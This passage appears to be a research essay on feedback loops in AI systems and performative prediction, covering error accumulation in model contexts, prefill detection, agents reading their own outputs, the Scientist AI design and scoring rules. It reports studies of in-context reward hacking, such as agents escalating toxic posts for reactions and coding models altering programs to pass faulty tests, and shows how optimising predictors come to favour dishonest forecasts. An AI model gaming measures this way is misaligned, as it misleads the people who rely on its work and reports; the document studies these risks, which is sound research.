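The pattern persisted in later models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares the risk of an unsupported claim right after another unsupported claim with the risk right after a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models grew. Part of this reflects topics a model knows nothing about. Among responses that contained both kinds of claim, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. Unsupported claims therefore cluster, but a hard stretch within a topic could also cause this.

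Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, examined the cause more directly by planting errors themselves. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect at the first turn, but even the best Qwen3 and Gemma3 models made an error within 15 turns at least half the time.

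Some of this is ordinary accumulation of errors, since a model that is right 99% of the time at every step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so the length of the text was not the problem for them. Planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

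Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards writing like someone who makes errors. This fits the analysis of the two boxes if the hidden variable is the writer's reliability. Someone who finds forty wrong sums in a ledger is right to expect more of them. But if a network that predicts the next line also writes it, the network adds a wrong sum to the ledger when it predicts one.

The effect did not appear in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. As a second explanation, they note that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the models didn't refer back to their old answers in their new reasoning. Showing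 other models only the most recent turns also helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on older turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

### Telling generated text from inserted text

To treat a sentence as its own choice, a model must be able to distinguish text it produced from text someone else put in its turn. Researchers test this ability with "prefills", in which they write part of the model's reply.

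In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers forced Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with a random word. When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually said it was an accident. The researchers then repeated the trial, but added the internal activity pattern for that word to the model's processing of the earlier text. The model more often accepted the word as intended, and it made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no such effect. The model's judgment therefore seems to depend partly on internal traces of what it was about to say, which the text doesn't record.

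*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In models trained to act as assistants, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. Each of five such models, tested on all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion. A model that had only learned to continue text showed no gap, consistent with the expectation that such a model treats its own text like any other. G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B whether its answer had been prefilled. It gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 on five topics, which the researchers had selected from eight because detection worked on them.

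Stronger models do not reliably distinguish inserted text from their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted arguments against a model's settled preferences on trivial matters, such as independent versus big-budget games. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was, and never denied writing text that was its own. With the most helpful prompts, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning. It often returned to its usual preference without reporting anything odd. On records of programming work, however, some of its apparent skill came from stray formatting tags left by the testing software, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work.

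Assistant training thus gives models some ability to recognize their own text, which Ortega and colleagues' remedy would need. In the two-box game, the remedy would also need the model to leave the probability of the prize at 0.5 after recognizing the pick as its own, and these experiments didn't measure such beliefs. Lower entropy shows that a model is more certain about its next words, but that certainty may come from a settled plan for the answer or from misplaced confidence in what it has already written.

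### When the loop runs through the world

So far the model's words have stayed in its context. An agent that uses tools also gets something back. A program appends both the action and the response, so that

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + (aₜ, oₜ)

where Cₜ is the context at step t, aₜ is what the model writes and oₜ is what the tool returns. On the analysis above, the model should treat aₜ as an intervention and oₜ as evidence. If a command fails, the error message should make the model less likely to write that command again.

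*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found the opposite in six very small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Given four candidate commands, the models assigned the one that would fail a probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after the failed command and its error message had entered the context. Most of the rise remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and the presence of the command accounted for 83% of the effect. Gumaan attributes this to copying, though a model that mistook the command for an expert's choice would behave in much the same way. Replacing the command with a description of what had failed removed 76% of the effect, but an instruction not to repeat the command didn't help.

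Larger agents can do better. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 56.8% of later errors in a run, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, but some types of error may be easier to fix and so account for many of the matching pairs.

The distinction between action and evidence is harder to maintain when a model's output changes a shared document. Suppose a laboratory's AI agent writes "compound C blocks the receptor" on an internal web page. A week later it searches for information on compound C, and the search returns the page. The agent's own sentence enters its context as an observation, with no indication of who wrote it. The agent can correctly learn that the page contains the sentence, but if it also treats the sentence as independent evidence about the chemistry, it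 makes the two-box mistake. Ortega and colleagues describe a longer version, in which generated text enters a web collection and training a new model on it confirms the old model's biases.

When an agent's outputs affect the world and the results return to its context, this loop can also push its outputs in a consistent direction. Suppose an agent writes social media posts and a program returns the number of reactions to each. If the context shows that angrier posts got more reactions, an agent asked for popular posts may write a still angrier one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives this kind of escalating toxicity as an example of agents processing their own outputs. The posts move towards more reactions as if the network had been trained to get them, although its weights haven't changed.

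Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when the score improves but what it was meant to measure does not. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied it with one model that wrote drafts and another that graded them, adding each draft and its grade to the input for the next. The effect was weaker with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, which suggested that the problem might disappear as models became more capable. Later results are less encouraging. *COBALT* (2026), which draws on 2024 work by Pan and colleagues, gave coding models feedback from incorrect tests they could not alter. Even recent models often changed their programs to pass the tests when they should have defended the correct version. In *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between success on the measured task and success on the real one grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. *SpecBench* attributes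 this to early steps capturing most of the genuine improvement, while later ones increasingly exploit the measure.

A single output in such a loop may be a harmless continuation of the text before it. The steering appears only over many rounds, and only if the context carries results from one round to the next.

### A fresh start for every question

The Scientist AI design tries to prevent information from carrying over between questions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed that each question should go to a "fresh instance" of the predictor. Identical questions should get the same answer, and the system resets any internal state the network builds up while reading a long question before it reads the next one. When the system averages over random hypotheses, the answers will match exactly only if the program also repeats the random draws. The definition of a predictor in the 2026 paper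 by Bengio and colleagues rules out any memory that the predictor can write to during one question and read during another.

The 2025 proposal also explains how someone could undo the safeguard and convert the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. The system would then update its picture of the world from call to call, as the tool-using agents do. Bengio and colleagues say they want to avoid this, at least when the system is meant to be non-agentic.

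The network inside an ordinary chatbot is already stateless in the 2026 paper's sense, because its next-token probabilities depend only on the context. The chatbot remembers a conversation because a surrounding program, the scaffold, puts the earlier turns back into each new context. The rule therefore has to cover the scaffold too, since a stateless network prevents little if the scaffold copies old answers into new questions. The 2026 paper accepts that a scaffold can combine the predictor with an untrusted agent, and that the whole system may then be an agent even though the predictor is not, but its argument doesn't cover the safety of such systems.

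Within a single question, the design does let samples into the context, since the predictor takes the truth values sampled for the Explainer's statements as given. These temporary suppositions do no lasting harm because the system averages over several branches and then discards them. If a program kept the branch in which the liver breaks down compound C and added it to the chemist's next question, the sample would become a lasting assumption.

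Gumaan also tried deleting the failed command and letting the model retry from a clean context. This made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because a model that always writes its most likely command will write the same one when given the same text. Similarly, a stateless predictor that misjudges compound C today will misjudge it tomorrow unless the question contains something new.

A user can also get around the rule by bringing the effects of one answer into the next question. Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving out every reference to the AI, in case a hidden goal-seeking process inside the network tries to reconstruct its situation from clues in the question. But a question can reflect earlier answers without mentioning the AI. If the chemist reads 0.65, runs the trial and types the result into her next question, the earlier answer will have led to that result and so to the new question,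 even though no program copied anything. The result is still good evidence about compound C, because it comes from the trial and not from the predictor's own opinion.

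## Predictions and hypotheses shown to people

When the chemist reads 0.65 and runs her trial, the predictor has affected the world through her. This takes several steps, any of which can fail. Someone has to read the output, change their mind because of it, and be able to act, and the outcome has to depend on what they do.

Suppose a trade newsletter prints a forecast that the only local supplier of a reagent used to make compound C will run out this month. A particular buyer has a 0.4 chance of reading it. If she does, there is a 0.5 chance that it worries her enough to want extra stock, and then a 0.5 chance that her budget allows a large order. If she places the order, there is a 0.6 chance that it empties a shelf that would otherwise have lasted. The probability that the forecast causes a shortage through this buyer is

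0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06

Although no single link looks weak, the forecast changes nothing through her 94 times in 100. A budget freeze would bring the product to zero, as would a subject that people can't influence. A whole city may read a rain forecast, believe it and carry umbrellas, but the last factor is zero because none of this affects whether it rains. At the other extreme, a hospital might have a rule that stops treatment when a score is too low. With links of 1, 0.95, 1 and 0.9, the product is about 0.86. Many forecasts therefore have little effect on what they predict, though a few have a large one.

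The number of readers matters too. If fifty buyers each independently had a 0.06 chance of emptying the shelf, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 0.95 (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). Real buyers also watch one another, which can strengthen the effect.

The philosopher Mertens (2024) describes a similar chain in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*. People find a prediction credible and rely on it, their reliance affects its subject, and the predicted outcome follows. People can find a prediction credible for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. For example, relatives defer to a doctor, hospital staff accept by default what a monitor displays, and people believe a forecast because others do. Mertens adds that stating a probability usually makes a medical claim more persuasive, even though it expresses uncertainty.

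### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

A forecast of a shortage can be self-fulfilling, because buyers who read it make the shortage more likely. The same forecast can be self-defeating if the supplier's production manager reads it and schedules an extra batch, which makes the shortage less likely. The forecast's effect depends on who reads it and what they want, so it can't be predicted from its wording alone.

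In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two kinds of hospital model. One predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange a follow-up visit that keeps the patient well. The other predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. If both models would have been right half the time without any intervention, the first will now look less accurate than that and the second more accurate.

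*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses an older example in which an economist forecasts a wheat glut and low prices, farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the glut never comes. Harel's account requires that the farmers react because they believe the forecast, which excludes some odd cases. Suppose a scientist predicts how many newspaper articles about research will appear next month, and editors cover the prediction only because the scientist is famous. Their coverage could make the number come true without any editor believing it. Such cases still matter for a predictor's safety, because its outputs can have effects even if nobody believes them.

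A prediction can also change how an outcome comes about without changing the outcome. Mertens describes a coma patient whose tests predict death or severe lasting damage, so doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies. If the patient would have died anyway, the prediction changed only how the death happened, but if the patient would have recovered, it changed the outcome. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so the doctors get no signal that they may have made a mistake.

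### When the data depend on the model

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts were impossible because publishing them would change the economy. Economists later showed that a forecast can in principle allow for its own effect. Machine learning researchers mostly ignored the problem until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave it a general mathematical form.

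Ordinary training assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once people act on that model. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

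Here z is a case together with its outcome, and the loss ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data used to test them.

The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics fits a bank. Suppose a bank sorts loan applicants into two equally large groups, strong and weak, and gives each a score, its predicted probability of repayment. If everyone had a score of 0.5, 70% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones would repay. But a higher score earns a lower interest rate, which makes repayment easier. If strong applicants get score p, the share of them who repay is

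f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25 × (p − 0.5)

Weak applicants get the score 1 − p, and a share 1 − f(p) of them repay. The bank starts from old data and gives strong applicants a score of 0.7, but 75% repay because of the lower interest rate. It retrains and gives them 0.75, and 76.25% repay. After a few more rounds, the score settles at about 0.767, which is also the share who repay.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this performatively stable. It has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own use generates, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. These can be different models, even in this simple example.

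| Model | Score of strong applicants | Strong who repay | Weak who repay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 0.70 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.767 | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.90 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.170 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between strong and weak applicants. It shows strong applicants a 90% chance of repaying when the figure is 80%, and weak applicants a 10% chance when the figure is 20%. Its average error is still lower, because the exaggerated scores push the two groups further apart and make their outcomes easier to predict. This harms weak applicants, who default more often.

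Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate the two ways to reduce performative risk. If φ is the model in use now and θ is its replacement,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on present data, and reducing it is learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the new model's effect on the data, and reducing it is steering. When the bank replaces its stable model with the optimal one, the first term rises from 0.179 to 0.197, so the new model is worse at predicting people as they are. Steering then lowers the loss by 0.027, to 0.170.

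This result is awkward because the predictor is meant to have no stake in events. Squared error normally rewards honest probabilities, but measuring it after the model's release is enough to favour dishonest ones, even though nobody gave the bank's model a preference about who defaults.

### When retraining settles

Retraining converged in the bank example because scores had only a modest effect on repayment. Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for convergence, ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The loss curves around its lowest point with a sharpness measured by γ, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data change. If the condition holds, exactly one model is stable, and each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ. In the bank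 example, the factor is 0.25, so the gap between the score and its stable value shrinks from 0.067 to 0.017 and then to 0.004.

Without these assumptions, retraining may not converge. Imagine a traffic service that forecasts how full a bridge will be. If it forecasts a fraction p of capacity, enough drivers change their route that the actual fraction is 1.25 − 1.5p. A forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.35. If the service then forecasts 0.35, the bridge is 0.725 full, and a forecast of 0.725 leads to about 0.16. A forecast of 0.5 would come true, but each new forecast is further from 0.5 than the last. In other cases, several forecasts would each come true if published.

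A stable model can still have bad effects, or even a high loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, and proposes ways to minimize performative risk directly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it collects never contradict it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, and efficient to find, however the predictions influence the data. But it also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Forecasts of society therefore don't have to fail, as Morgenstern worried they must, but an accurate forecast may have helped to create a bad outcome.

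### Measuring the effect of a display

The bank needs to know how many strong applicants would repay if they received a different score. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write this quantity as

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

where X is what the bank knows about an applicant, Ŷ is the prediction, and Y is the outcome. Past records often can't answer the question, because a model usually gives the same score to everyone with the same features. If all strong applicants received 0.7, the records can't separate the effect of being strong from the effect of the score.

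The researchers identify three situations in which records can be enough. The simplest is when the system adds some randomness to its predictions, so that similar people receive different ones. The second is when predictions are rounded, because two nearly identical applicants may fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. The third is when the prediction depends on people's features in a much more complicated way than the outcome does. All three require that someone recorded the predictions, which ordinary datasets of features and outcomes leave out.

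Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also review a measure of how far a company could move people if it tried, called performative power. It is the furthest that any one change to the company's system would move users' data, such as their clicks or purchases, on average across all users. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, while two firms with interchangeable services have none. A forecast that is harmless from a minor service can therefore be consequential when it comes from one that everyone uses.

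Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for online search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results on people's own screens, imitating updates to the search algorithm. Because the arrangement was random, the team could attribute differences in clicks to it. They collected tens of thousands of clicks during ordinary browsing, which give strong evidence about how what a screen displays affects what a person does next. A click alone, however, doesn't show whether someone changed their mind or bought anything.

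### Believing that an AI has predicted one's choice

People may react to a prediction before they know what it is. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four online studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. The contents were fixed before they chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

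In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the guaranteed dollar in Box A when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had filled Box B. In the second, with 601 participants, the shares were 45.0% and 15.3%. Exchanging messages with a chatbot before choosing made no significant difference. Across both studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Giving it up loses a participant a quarter of their possible earnings if Box B is full and all of them if it is empty, so average earnings fell by between 10.7% and 42.9%.

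Predictions from human experts have the effect too. In a third study, which used imagined situations such as a job interview, 26.7% of choices followed the same pattern with an AI prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's prediction and 10.6% with no prediction.

No algorithm predicted anything in these studies, so the results show what people do when they believe that a machine can foresee their choices. They also suggest that withholding an answer may not remove its influence. Participants did not know what the prediction was when they chose, but many still changed their behaviour because they thought one existed.

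In a final study, 201 participants played the same game for five rounds and saw the prediction after each choice. For some participants, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others, it always predicted that they would take both. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the predictions never changed. Nearly all of the rise came from the second group, who increasingly took both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% of that group took Box B alone.

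Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but belief in the AI probably explains only part of it. In the second group, Box B was empty in every round, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and then learned why. Those losses would teach people to take both boxes whatever they thought of the AI, and participants' average estimate of its accuracy did stay near 57.6% throughout. The prediction came true largely because it determined the payoffs, much as a bank's score determines an interest rate. Belief in the AI may better explain why 30.6% still gave up the dollar in the last round, twice the share in the earlier study's random condition.

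### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Some of the strongest effects of showing people predictions are in medicine, because hospitals often base treatment on a score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the treatment's side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours live less long on average, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though it would have helped them because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation.

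Suppose that the two groups are equally large, and that the figures are as follows.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival with radiotherapy | 70% | 50% |
| Six-month survival without it | 70% | 30% |
| Before the model | Treated | Treated |
| After the model | Treated | Untreated |

The hospital might check the model with a standard measure called the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the AUC is 0.60. After the hospital adopts the model, twenty more of every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. The groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the AUC rises to 0.70 and the model appears to have improved.

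Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen more generally. Under their assumptions, if treatment helps every group and doctors reserve it for patients with good predictions, the AUC can't fall after deployment. Whether a rise is good depends on what doctors did before. The gap in outcomes between patients with good and poor predictions widens either because those with poor predictions lost a useful treatment, if doctors previously treated everyone, or because those with good predictions gained one, if doctors previously treated nobody.

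A model is calibrated if, for example, about half of the patients it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive. Checking calibration would reveal the problem here, since only 30% of the patients given a 50% chance now survive. But calibration doesn't reliably separate good models from bad ones either. The paper proves that a model can stay calibrated before and after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment has no effect. A model that saves lives by directing treatment to high-risk patients will therefore become miscalibrated, and a hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw it.

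These results come from theorems and simulations, not patient records, and they assume a single binary feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In some simulations, the AUC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Unlike accuracy, this comparison measures the effect of showing the prediction.

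Rigid rules can make such errors last. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If people who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that line, they stop receiving ECMO and their survival may get worse. ECMO might later improve enough to save them, but the records wouldn't show this because no such patient would have received it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) adds that a system which learns from its own decisions could treat those deaths as proof that treatment was futile.

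### Showing a hypothesis instead of a number

All these systems display a score, a ranking or a claim that a prediction exists. The Scientist AI could also display its sampled hypotheses, which Bengio and colleagues call an "explanation trace". They compare the trace to a sketch of a proof, which can justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than a probability alone. They also want people to be able to inspect the reasoning. For example, if the system's best explanation of some data involves a scheming agent, that agent should appear in some of the traces.

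The trace shows a reader individual samples that would each have had little effect if they had only been averaged with the others. Suppose the chemist receives the answer 0.65, averaged over 100 draws, along with the hypotheses from three of those draws. Each draw has a 0.3 probability of including the liver hypothesis, so there is a 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 chance that none of the three includes it. If she sees it, she orders a test of how liver enzymes affect the compound; otherwise she goes straight to the trial. Her choice of experiment therefore depends on which draws the system happened to display, although the number on her screen is the same.

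The scaffold could print the predictor's probability next to each statement, so that she reads "the liver breaks down compound C: 0.3". This would correct the impression that a displayed sentence is a finding. She still wouldn't learn about hypotheses that the trace leaves out, and if Mertens is right about the persuasive effect of figures, the probabilities might also make the displayed hypotheses more convincing.

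The rule that identical questions get identical answers also causes trouble when the system displays samples, because it makes the program repeat its random draws. Suppose a hundred laboratories ask about compound C and each sees one sampled hypothesis. With fresh draws, about 30 would see the liver hypothesis and could test it while others pursued something else. With repeated draws, either all of them see it or none do. The rule barely matters when the system reports an average of many draws, which would come out nearly the same anyway. But when it displays a sampled hypothesis, a single random draw can determine which experiment a whole field chooses.

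Text also gives a system far more possible outputs than a probability score does. A probability written with ten binary digits has about 1,000 possible values. A vocabulary of 1,000 words can form 10⁶⁰ strings of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones far outnumber the possible scores. A user can narrow this gap by asking many questions, but the user then chooses their topics. A displayed sentence can introduce something the chemist never asked about, such as a higher dose or a colleague's honesty.

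Hypotheses about chemistry aren't performative in the strict sense, since showing them to people doesn't change the chemistry. But it does change whether a trial takes place, who takes the drug and which data exist afterwards. Performative risk would miss these effects if it measured only the error of the original statement. A true hypothesis, or one with a perfectly accurate probability attached, can still lead to a trial that harms patients.

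Showing people a hypothesis about someone can affect that person. In one of the system's samples, the night manager planned to steal the stock of compound C. This sample barely raised the predicted risk when the system averaged it with the others. If the laboratory's director reads it in a trace, she may take it as an accusation and suspend him. The stock then stays where it is, and she can't know whether he would have taken it.

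Q̃ doesn't include the trace, so asking about the effects of publishing 0.65 covers only part of the release. To check the whole release, a guardrail would also need to estimate what happens if the chemist reads these particular sentences, and that estimate could differ for every possible trace.

### When a displayed hypothesis changes events

None of the experiments above showed scientists a hypothesis and recorded what they tested next. Naito and Shirado cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Hao, Xu and colleagues, whose title reports that AI tools "expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus". This fits the worry about many laboratories reading the same suggestion, but it concerns AI tools in general. To measure the effect of reading the hypotheses themselves, a study could give every laboratory the same probability, show sampled hypotheses to a random half, and compare the experiments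 that the two halves run.

Until such results exist, the chain gives some guidance. A displayed hypothesis changes events only if the reader would otherwise have done something else. A chemist who already planned to test the liver would do so even if the trace left it out. The reader also needs the equipment and money to test the hypothesis, and some later decision has to depend on the result.

People can act on a hypothesis with less belief in it than they would need to act on a forecast. Harel's farmers changed crops because they thought the price would fall, but scientists often test ideas they expect to be false. If a test costs $1,000 and confirming the hypothesis would be worth $100,000, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.05 is worth testing, because its expected value is $5,000. A hypothesis can therefore change what the chemist does even if it hardly changes her beliefs.

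How much this matters depends on what it takes to check the hypothesis. A mathematician can read a proof sketch, find the mistake and discard it, losing only a few hours. For compound C, a laboratory test can easily rule out some hypotheses, but the only way to find out whether the drug helps patients is to give it to them.

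## When several published answers would come true

Consider again the trade newsletter that forecasts a shortage of a reagent. Suppose buyers stock up more when the printed probability is higher, so that the chance of a shortage is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

where p is the probability the newsletter prints. A function like f, which gives the probability of an event for every prediction that someone might publish about it, is a response curve. If the newsletter prints 0.3, the chance of a shortage is 0.48, so the forecast was too low. If it prints 0.9, the chance is 0.84, so the forecast was too high. Only 0.75 comes true, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. A prediction is self-consistent, or a fixed point of the response curve, when f(p) = p.

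In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a correct public prediction can exist. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits them with the result and notes that they drew on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A graph shows why the result holds for a yes-or-no event. The response curve can't start below the diagonal f(p) = p, because a probability can't be less than 0, and it can't end above the diagonal, because a probability can't be more than 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

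### One answer, several or none

The number of self-consistent answers depends on how strongly the event responds to the forecast. If raising the published probability by one percentage point always moves the actual probability by less than a point, up or down, there is exactly one self-consistent answer. The newsletter's curve has a slope of 0.6, so 0.75 is the only answer. A smooth curve can have several answers only if the actual probability somewhere rises at least as fast as the published one. Most forecasts have much weaker effects than that.

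Bank runs are a plausible exception. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a run on a bank. A higher forecast leads more depositors to withdraw their money. With the response curve in the paper, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing any of them makes it the actual probability of a run.

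If the curve has a jump, there may be no self-consistent answer. Suppose the reagent supplier orders an emergency delivery whenever the newsletter prints 0.5 or more. The chance of a shortage is 0.6 without the delivery and 0.1 with it. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low, and any forecast of 0.5 or above is too high.

For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that the scaffold release a prediction that roughly minimizes the mismatch between p and f(p). If the newsletter prints two decimal places, the smallest mismatch is at 0.49. The supplier then orders nothing and the shortage happens 60% of the time, so the forecast is 0.11 too low. At 0.50, the supplier places an order and the shortage happens 10% of the time, so the forecast is 0.40 too high. The most nearly accurate forecast is therefore the highest one that doesn't prompt the supplier to order.

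### Why the best score goes to a false forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. Squared error has this property only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, which is why it failed in the bank example. When a forecast does affect its event, the expected squared error of printing p is

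f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (f(p) − p)²

The first term measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the event's actual probability. If f is constant, a forecaster can reduce only the second term, which is zero when it honestly reports the actual probability. If f depends on the forecast, a forecaster can also reduce the first term by publishing a forecast that makes the event easier to predict.

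| Newsletter prints | Chance of a shortage | Error from uncertainty | Error from misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.2496 | 0.0324 | 0.2820 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.1000 |

For this curve the total simplifies to 0.3 − 0.2p², which falls as p rises. A predictor that maximizes its score would therefore publish that a shortage is certain. Buyers would then empty the shelves in nine months out of ten, so the forecast would still be false. Misreporting adds 0.01 to the total, but the lower uncertainty reduces it by almost ten times as much.

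A newsletter that refits its forecast to what happened, as the bank did, ends up at the self-consistent answer instead. Starting from 0.3, it prints 0.48, then 0.588, then about 0.653, approaching 0.75. Each refit removes 40% of the remaining distance. It matches the forecast to the latest rate without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed that rate. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods of this kind because they lead to honest forecasts and don't select a fixed point based on its score.

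### How large the misreport can be

Two results from Oesterheld and colleagues show that the newsletter example is not unusual. First, no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response curve on which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast but another forecast scores better. This holds even if the curve's slope must be below 1, so that a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome's probability. Second, if someone draws a smooth response curve at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the chance is zero that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

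A little calculus shows why. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the event has probability q. For a strictly proper rule, G is bowl-shaped: with squared error, it is lowest at 0.5 and rises towards both certainties. If the forecaster raises p slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + G′(p) × f′(p)

The first part rewards moving the forecast towards the event's actual probability, and the second rewards moving that probability towards values where honest forecasts score better. At a self-consistent answer the first part is zero, so the forecaster gains by moving away from it unless the second part is also zero. The second part is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there, which for squared error is true only at 0.5.

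If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the two parts cancel, and the misreport is

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

For squared error, the right-hand side is f′(p) × (p − 0.5). Suppose the newsletter had less influence, with f(p) = 0.45 + 0.3p. The self-consistent answer would be about 0.64, but printing 0.75 would score best, and the chance of a shortage would then be 0.675.

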